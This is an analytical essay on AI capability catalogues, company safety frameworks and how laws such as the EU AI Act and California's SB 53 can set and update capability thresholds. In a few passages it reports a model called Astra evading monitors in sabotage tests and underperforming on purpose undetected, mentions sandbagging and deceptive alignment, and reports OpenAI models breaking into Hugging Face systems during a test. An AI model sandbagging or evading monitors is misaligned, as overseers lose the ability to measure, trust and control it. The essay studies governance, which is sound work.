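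However, profiles can miss narrow changes that matter for safety. A company might train expert knowledge of chemical weapons into a model, or train it out. None of the four domains covers knowledge, so the distance between the model's profiles before and after training could be close to zero. Training that makes a model more likely to cause harm could be missed in the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding propensities to the profile but leave that for later work. A regulator concerned about systemic risk would also need at least the knowledge dimensions.

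Testing every modified version would take a lot of work, so they also consider proxies such as the compute or data used in a modification. They think a proxy needs experiments to support it. Researchers would apply a method such as fine-tuning in varying amounts and check whether the amount predicts the change in the model's profile. The relationship would differ between methods, and also between adding and removing a skill, since removing one is much easier. The Commission's one-third rule doesn't make these distinctions.

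Under this proposal, prompting techniques, scaffolds and tools don't count as changes to the model. An agent could therefore improve a great deal through a better scaffold without its model counting as new.

### A single score for high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, take up the second legal question and don't use ADeLe. They combine benchmark scores through principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how models differ. In their example, with 33 models and four benchmarks, this sum explains 69% of the variance. The table shows the weights and how GPT-4o's results contribute to its score:

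| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 2.60 | 73.5% | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 | 43.9% | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 | 47.6% | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 90.2% | 1.79 |

The contributions add up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives GPT-4o a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding the weights.

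The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o for illustration, and nine of the 33 models score at least as high. If the reference were o1-preview, only two would. The complicated weights matter much less than the choice of reference model, since a plain average of the four benchmarks, which is close to a simplified version the study also offers, selects the same nine models.

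Using a reference model fits the legal definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones, but it doesn't make borderline cases easier to decide. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about three more correct answers on GPQA Diamond (1.6 percentage points) would have put it above GPT-4o.

The study's robustness tests don't examine such cases directly, because they measure changes in the whole ranking. Removing any one benchmark leaves a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original order. At 0.91, about 23 of the 528 pairs of models swap places. The ranking is stable enough for a league table, but if a model swaps places with the reference model, its provider's legal duties change.

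Errors in testing can do more damage. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise a proof of concept. A provider that wanted to avoid the systemic-risk rules could produce such a result deliberately. The study proposes standard test procedures, and proposes that the regulator's result prevail if the regulator gets much better performance with the methods the provider claimed to have used.

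Models would take the tests in stages to save effort. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for instance, would need no further testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also include two agentic benchmarks, in which models could run code and edit files: a subset of SWE-bench Verified and a benchmark on machine-learning engineering. The worked example includes neither, so the published weights do not cover agentic tasks.

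They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. By July 2025 they already considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Frequent updates would keep the standard close to the most advanced models, but older models would stop meeting it, even though a model that can help with a cyberattack doesn't become less dangerous when a stronger one appears. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

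## Lists of dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks and law

A model's classification under the EU AI Act determines whether its provider has to manage systemic risks. Companies manage these risks with a different kind of capability catalogue: a short list of capabilities that could cause serious harm, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. AI companies first wrote these lists for themselves. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These company frameworks became a foundation for rules in the EU, California and New York.

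### Thresholds based on harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during the model's development.

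ADeLe's level for a biology question depends only on the question, while OpenAI's threshold also depends on who is asking, what they could do without the model and how much damage they could cause. An ability of 5 in natural sciences therefore doesn't show whether a model has reached High, because the model might answer graduate-level questions and still be no use to a novice whose experiment keeps failing. OpenAI also compares each model with the tools available at a fixed date. If it used the latest tools instead, including other AI models, every release might look like a small improvement and none would cross the threshold.

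Harm also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. ADeLe defines a model's ability as the difficulty level at which it succeeds half of the time, but an attacker can manage with a much lower success rate. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a target on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). On a success curve with steepness k = 1, a model succeeds 5% of the time at tasks 2.9 levels above its ability.

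### The EU's open list

Providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, every signatory has to assess four specified risks:

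- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter lists possible sources of these and other risks: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. The ability to use tools is a capability, for instance, while access to them is an affordance. The capabilities have no scales, and some entries combine abilities that a general catalogue would separate. Here is a rough comparison of six of them with ADeLe:

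| Capability in the Code | Closest dimensions in ADeLe v1.0 |
|---|---|
| Adaptively learning new tasks | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Mind modelling; verbal expression |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Partly logical reasoning and critical thinking |
| Self-reasoning, such as recognising a test | Partly calibrating knowns and unknowns |
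| Offensive cyber capabilities | Formal and applied sciences, logical reasoning and others |
| Controlling physical systems | None |

An ADeLe profile could provide some evidence about the first five. But good teachers need mind modelling and verbal expression as much as manipulators do, so high scores on both wouldn't show that a model is dangerous.

The appendix is explicitly non-exhaustive, and providers must look for risks beyond the four. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessors at error recovery, which the Code doesn't mention. The provider starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers what it knows about the model, past incidents and any warnings from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. If better recovery would make cyberattacks harder to stop,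 the provider includes it in its analysis of cyber offence. If better recovery creates a separate systemic risk, the provider must write scenarios for that risk, evaluate the model, decide what level of risk is acceptable and report all this to the AI Office. Neither case requires an amendment to the Code. Providers must also do open-ended testing, which may turn up abilities that nobody thought to list.

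This flexibility makes providers harder to compare. One provider may deal with error recovery under cyber offence, another under loss of control, and a third may decide that it doesn't matter. Even for the four specified risks, the Code prescribes only the form of the tiers. Providers must define them in terms of capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Since each provider writes its own tiers, two models at "tier 2" for cyber offence may have very different abilities.

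### How OpenAI revised its list

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. For the second version, in April 2025, it set five criteria for tracking a capability:

1. Plausible: the capability could lead to severe harm by an identifiable path.
2. Measurable: evaluations can follow the potential for that harm closely.
3. Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
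4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent it.

Three "tracked categories" met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five more capabilities in "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. The five are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

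A research category is a sensible place for a capability that nobody can measure yet, much like an experimental dimension in a general catalogue. But requiring tracked capabilities to be measurable can exclude the more severe risks. OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities off the tracked list because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, even though its analysis suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones.

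The most disputed change was the removal of persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to handle them through usage policies and misuse investigations. OpenAI didn't specify in its explanation which of the five criteria persuasion failed, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would bring it back. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the downgrading and exclusion of key risk areas and warned that the change log was incomplete.

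The log covers one important change only indirectly. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk, whereas the new version allows it to release High models with sufficient safeguards. The log describes a new way of judging safeguards and the removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI says played no operational role. Experts were divided about the revision, with some praising its clearer categories and attention to emerging threats.

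Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement by speeding up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate for "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to stop, and that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up instead. The three-year estimate holds if "several" means about seven months, which would give 35 months of progress, but three months would give only 15. This ambiguity supports the post's other complaint, that nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the line. The post proposes halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months, or about 350 working hours. The longest task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 takes 30 hours, so the proposal would need a test with much longer tasks.

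### The first model at the top level

During a test in summer 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity. OpenAI never gave them that rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in a different model, Astra.

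OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. A model qualifies for it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and found two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark on a browser component. This evidence is impressive, but OpenAI hasn't specified how many systems count as "many". A rubric with anchor examples might have narrowed the disagreement over the earlier models.

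The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in some training, much stricter isolation of test environments, and plans to develop the framework further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes these plans as a rewrite. But the September assessment still applied the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced. It had described those safeguards in blog posts, and it is debatable whether that amounts to specifying a standard.

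The rating also means that OpenAI needs a fourth tier for cyber offence under the EU Code. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and with Californian law, has only three, and the third has the same wording as Critical. General catalogues also need a new level when systems reach their top one, but OpenAI's new tier would have to trigger new safeguards as well.

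### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its list of dangerous capabilities. Its original domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. For each domain, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) also mentions deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims.

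Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. It said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It also sharpened its other definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. The main objection to a critical level for manipulation comes from OpenAI, which argues that companies can deal with influence campaigns better by monitoring models in use than by testing them before release. But companies can do both, and a test before release could show how much monitoring a model needs.

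*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. These trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. OpenAI had dropped its lower levels a year earlier because nothing depended on them. Google DeepMind's new levels do have consequences, which is a good reason to include them, though every extra threshold creates more borderline cases.

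Anthropic has changed both the number and the role of its capability thresholds. Under earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that passed certain thresholds needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3. In March 2025, Anthropic added a second threshold for CBRN weapons and split its threshold for AI research into two, one for automating the work of junior researchers and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

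Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a more fundamental change. It centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. It covers the old safety levels only in an appendix of notes. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They add that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies react. A risk report can give outsiders much more explanation than a threshold, but it is harder to compare with another company's.

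Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, after almost one revision a month on average since February, so citations of it need the full version number.

### Reading old assessments against a new list

Company frameworks usually give a verdict, such as "High" or "not High", instead of a score. If a company raises a threshold without otherwise changing it, models that were below the old threshold are also below the new one, but the others need to be reassessed. If it lowers the threshold, models that had reached it still do, but those that hadn't need to be reassessed. For example, an old finding that a Google model hadn't reached a critical level doesn't show whether it would have reached the new tracked level below it.

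A change in what a category covers is harder to deal with. This table follows OpenAI's four original categories through its later documents:

| 2023 category | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Can a rating carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Cyber offence | From 2025: High is tier 2, Critical is tier 3 |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; the rest in research | CBRN | From 2025, for biological and chemical only |
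| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; two research categories | Loss of control | No |
| Persuasion | Removed | Harmful manipulation, without defined tiers | No |

Model autonomy is the hardest to follow because OpenAI first split it and then combined parts of it with deception. To reach tier 2 for loss of control, a model has to match human experts at long, complex tasks and also evade detection reliably. The framework has no clear place for a model that does only one of these. Astra comes close to being such a model, because it does expert-level work but only sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks in tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Rating the two abilities on separate scales would avoid this problem.

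A verdict can become outdated even if the threshold stays the same. OpenAI treats each evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better scaffolds may bring out more. A "not High" rating from 2025 therefore means the evaluators didn't find High capabilities with the methods they had. As with ability scores, stored results would let someone reassess the model under a new definition.

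### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Both SB 53 and the EU Code leave the thresholds to the companies, but they differ in what companies have to define, publish and update:

| | SB 53 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
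| Status | Binding law | Voluntary way of meeting duties under the AI Act |
| Define | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Measurable capability tiers for the four specified risks; tiers or other criteria for further ones |
| Publish | The framework, with limited redactions, and a report on each new model | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Give to the regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use | The full framework and model reports |
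| Update | Yearly review; publication of material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Yearly assessment, or sooner if needed; version number, date and change log |

The public sees more of a company's framework in California than in the EU, where the regulator receives more than the public does. The EU's Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These estimates would help a catalogue's maintainers decide which levels to write next.

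The lists of risks in SB 53 and the Code overlap only partly. SB 53 covers models that give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. Only the Code mentions manipulation, which probably explains why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a year after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list.

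OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for manipulation. This seems hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets providers use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the four it specifies. However, the public document is a summary, and the full version for the AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI's two frameworks also define serious harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework sets the level at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework follows SB 53 and sets it at more than 50 deaths (the act also counts serious injuries) or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The second framework's financial limit is more than 100 times lower, but its tier 2 has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's High level in biology and cybersecurity. If OpenAI had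 derived its capability thresholds from the amount of harm, the lower limit should have led to a lower threshold in at least some cases. The thresholds seem to depend more on recognisable steps in capability, such as automating an attack from start to finish.

### Would shared rubrics help?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 have rules for updating the policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development and seven cover capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Even companies that use the same headings define their thresholds differently, as the fivefold and twofold speed-ups show. A shared rubric would let a regulator check whether one company's "High" is equivalent to another's "critical". SB 53 offers a way to introduce one, because it requires developers to describe how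 they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, 2025).

The need for secrecy is a serious obstacle to a shared bioweapons rubric, because realistic anchor examples for the top levels could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI publishes the five stages that its evaluations cover, from ideation to release, without the sensitive details. A shared rubric could do the same, with harmless substitute examples in the public version and the real ones held by a government institute. That would make it harder for outside researchers to check the ratings, but they can't check the companies' current ratings either.

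Companies also have different threat models. If a company lets users download a model, users can train away its refusals, so the evaluation has to account for further training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users and block them. The same capability is more dangerous in a downloadable model, which is a good reason to set different thresholds. It is a much weaker reason to use different scales, because a shared scale would show how far apart the thresholds are.

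The risk of training to the test is greater for public test items than for public rubrics. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that first became public between June and August 2026. Evaluators could similarly replace test items while keeping the rubric stable.

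Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, a company may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, since a high one brings costs and delays. It could train a model to fail or refuse the kinds of question in the test while leaving most of the underlying knowledge intact. The model may also underperform on purpose, and when testers at OpenAI pushed Astra to do this, OpenAI's monitors failed to notice. A shared rubric can't solve these problems, so evaluators would also need secret test items, access to a version of the model without refusals, and independence from the company.

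Cybersecurity looks like the best place to start. A program can check whether an attack on a test system worked, and the examples need not be as sensitive as in biology. METR's example framework already includes a measurable tier, which a model reaches if it can solve, half of the time, offensive cyber challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and the 50% criterion understates what a patient attacker could do. Still, outsiders could use this measure to compare models from companies with different thresholds, such as two hours for a company that releases its models for download and eight hours for one that does not.

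## How a law can refer to a catalogue that changes

A company can rewrite its own list of dangerous capabilities in weeks. A law takes longer to amend, and the people who draft it usually don't control the catalogue it relies on. If the law sets a threshold at level 4 and the maintainers then move the same tasks to level 3, somebody has to decide which "level 4" the law means. Drafters can settle this in advance in four ways:

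| Option | Legal certainty | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the dimensions into the statute | High | Slow, since every change needs a vote | Elected members decide |
| Cite a dated edition | High while people can still use that edition | Slow, since someone must amend the citation | Whoever amends the citation decides |
| Cite the edition in force | Low, since duties can change overnight | Immediate | The maintainers in effect change the law |
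| Empower an agency to update | Moderate | Months, if the agency acts | The agency decides, often subject to a veto |

The first option suits short definitions better than it suits ADeLe's 18 rubrics, which contain about 324 anchor examples in total. Few parliaments would want to debate details such as whether finding suitcases in a video feed belongs at level 2 or 3.

US federal regulations use the second option. When a regulation incorporates an outside standard, the reference covers only the approved edition. For a catalogue, the edition has to include more than the rubrics. ADeLe v1.0 uses GPT-4o to rate items, so if OpenAI withdraws that model, nobody can rate new items exactly as that edition did. A law that cites ADeLe v1.0 should therefore also cite the stored annotations and a set of human ratings, which will outlast the model.

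Under the third option, the maintainers hold a power that voters never gave them. Microsoft Research helped build ADeLe, so a revision could change the legal duties of Microsoft's competitors. Some American state courts have struck down open-ended references to private standards for similar reasons.

A compromise is to cite "version 1, including minor updates". Under the numbering rule for catalogues, corrections and additions that leave old scores valid would take effect automatically, while a version 2 would need a new decision. This works only if the maintainers label their changes correctly. In March 2026, METR issued a correction that changed its time horizons but not the version number, so a law that cited "Time Horizon 1.1" would have changed too.

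Whichever option they choose, legislators should make sure that people can read the cited text. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in knowing what the law requires. The same reasoning seems to cover rubrics, but it is harder to apply to secret test items, which lose their value once they are public.

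### What the European Commission can change

The EU AI Act uses the fourth option for models with systemic risk. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Another provision allows the Commission to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria, which it uses to designate individual models.

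The Commission does this through delegated acts, which can change only "non-essential" parts of a law. The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from each member state.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
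4. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both say they won't.

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act, so if Parliament disliked one rubric out of 18, it would have to accept or reject the whole package. Either institution can also revoke the power to adopt such acts at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

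The Commission can change only the provisions listed in Article 97 by delegated act, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 isn't among them. It could add a catalogue to the benchmarks for systemic risk this way, but it would need new legislation to write a capability threshold into the definition of "general-purpose", as some of the Joint Research Centre's studies would allow. It could put the threshold in its guidelines instead, but those aren't binding.

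There is no sign that the Commission has used either power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans to update the compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the systemic-risk criteria as a lower priority. The threshold had not changed by July.

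The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months to go through the full legislative process, from proposal to adoption. Delegated acts have a quicker procedure, but that doesn't help if the Commission is undecided. Even if the Commission acted promptly, several months of consultation followed by three to six months for objections would leave the law most of a year behind a catalogue that changes annually.

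The flexibility also creates uncertainty for companies. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises this uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible but unclear legal category. A dated catalogue with a numerical threshold would remove some of it, since a provider could test its model before release and see roughly how it compared with the threshold.

A catalogue could also become a harmonised standard, an official European standard that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, but it wouldn't determine which companies have duties. Its timing would also depend on the standards bodies and the Commission. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems, and the first of these standards appeared only in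 October 2026. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the delays as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. A law that relies on a catalogue should therefore take effect only after the edition it cites exists.

### The levels of driving automation

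Vehicle law has already dealt with a technical scale that changes. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes a standard called J3016 with six levels of driving automation:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person, with at most warnings or momentary help |
| 1 | A person, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, but a person supervises constantly |
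| 3 | The system, in certain conditions, with a person ready to take over when asked |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions, without needing a person to take over |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive |

SAE published the J3016 standard in January 2014 and revised it in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. California's 2018 regulations on autonomous vehicles incorporated the September 2016 edition by date and applied to levels 3 to 5. SAE published its next revision about two months after the regulations took effect, but the legal definition stayed the same. Britain wrote its own test into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Roughly, a vehicle counts as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The act doesn't use the SAE levels, so a new edition of J3016 can't change which vehicles it covers.

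The revisions seem to have caused little disruption because SAE kept the six levels and the main boundaries between them. The 2021 edition, for example, clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4 and defined remote driving and remote assistance. A law that refers to an older edition lacks these clarifications, but the vehicles it covers probably stay at the same level.

An earlier change was more confusing. In 2013, the US road safety agency NHTSA published its own scale, whose top level, 4, covered vehicles that drive themselves for an entire trip. In 2016 it switched to SAE's scale, which divides the equivalent vehicles between levels 4 and 5. "Level 4" in an American document from 2015 can therefore refer to either scale.

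AI catalogues are unlikely to be as stable as J3016. SAE's levels describe what a manufacturer designed a feature to do, and according to the standard, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. This keeps the levels stable but gives manufacturers a lot of influence over them. California's regulator treated Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as level 2 because a driver had to supervise it, so Tesla didn't need an autonomous-vehicle testing permit for it. A capability catalogue measures performance, which makes it harder for a company to choose its own level. But the measurements can shift whenever the annotators or test battery change, so a law needs a way to convert them.

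### Moving a threshold to a new scale

Suppose a law applies extra duties to models that average 4.0 or more on a catalogue. The maintainers publish a new version, and bridge items show that scores convert by the formula new = 0.8 × old + 0.2, so an old 4.0 is equivalent to a new 3.4. The table applies this formula to the averages that Burden and colleagues calculated for eight models, assuming that every dimension converts in the same way.

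| Model | Old score | New score | Covered at 4.0 | Covered at 3.4 | Covered at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5.33 | 4.46 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 3.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 3.72 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 3.50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.32 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.18 | No | No | Yes |
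| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.14 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.10 | No | No | Yes |

The old law covers the first four models, and a threshold of 3.4 on the new scale covers the same four. If nobody converts the threshold, it stays at 4.0, which on the new scale is equivalent to 4.75 on the old one. The law then stops covering three of these models, although they are as capable as before. If the legislator rounds 3.4 down to 3 to get a whole number, the law covers four additional models.

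The effects reverse if the law requires a minimum ability, for example by allowing hospitals to use only models that score at least 4.0. Hospitals would then have to stop using three suitable models if the threshold were not converted.

Even a careful conversion leaves some doubt about borderline models. GPT-4o is only 0.08 below the threshold of 3.4, and it would also be covered if the correct equivalent were 3.3. By the earlier linking arithmetic, a regulator would need at least a hundred bridge items to decide with any confidence whether the law covers it.

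A transition clause could contain these elements:

> (1) Every threshold refers to version 1.0.0 of the catalogue, used with the annotator, test battery and estimation method listed in the annex. The agency keeps copies of all four. (2) A new version has no legal effect until the agency adopts it. (3) When the agency adopts a version that changes existing scores, it publishes the equivalent of each threshold under the new version to at least one decimal place, with its margin of error and supporting data. (4) The agency may not use a conversion to make a rule stricter or more lenient; any such change requires a separate act. (5) The new thresholds apply to models released six months or more after adoption. Earlier models keep their classification until they are retested under the new version, which must happen within two years. (6) If a retested model scores within the margin of error of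 the threshold, its old classification stands. (7) If no valid conversion exists, the old version continues to apply until the agency openly sets a new threshold as a policy decision.

The fourth element matters because governments may want to move the threshold for other reasons, as France and Germany did. If the agency combined that change with a conversion, outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the difference was technical. The two-year limit prevents old and new scales from remaining in use side by side indefinitely. (The six months and two years are only suggestions.)

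The seventh element covers cases where a dimension has changed meaning, or where the levels have an order but no reliable spacing. In the second case, the old threshold may fall between two new levels. The agency could avoid the problem by defining the threshold through a fixed set of tasks, such as "solves at least half of the 300 reference items". Relabelling those items wouldn't affect the rule. If they leaked into training data, though, the agency would have to replace them and show that the replacements were equally hard.

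### A profile or one number

A single number is easier to apply, and to challenge in court, than separate levels for each dimension. It suits a broad question, such as whether a model is general-purpose, though an average can hide a serious weakness or a dangerous strength. For narrower risks, the law should name the relevant dimensions. A rule on cyberattacks might require a minimum level in both formal sciences and error recovery, plus a direct test of hacking skills.

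A rule that covered any model with a high score on at least one of ADeLe's 18 dimensions would be less reliable. Suppose a model is slightly below the threshold on every dimension, and measurement error has a 5% chance of lifting each score above it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 60%

With two named dimensions and a rule that either is enough, the chance of error is about 10%. Real errors are probably correlated, which would make the first figure lower, but the problem grows with every dimension the maintainers add. A rule that refers to "any dimension" would also become stricter with each addition, without the legislator deciding on it. It seems best for the law to set thresholds on a few named dimensions and require the whole profile to be published as supporting evidence.

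### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on a much simpler measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of N successive pieces of text, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

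perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower values of both are better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have dropped below 0.8. These figures must be losses, because perplexity can't be below 1.

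Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step up would require safeguards. ADeLe's levels provide a unit for comparing AI with people, at least in principle and up to about level 10, whereas perplexity has no obvious one.

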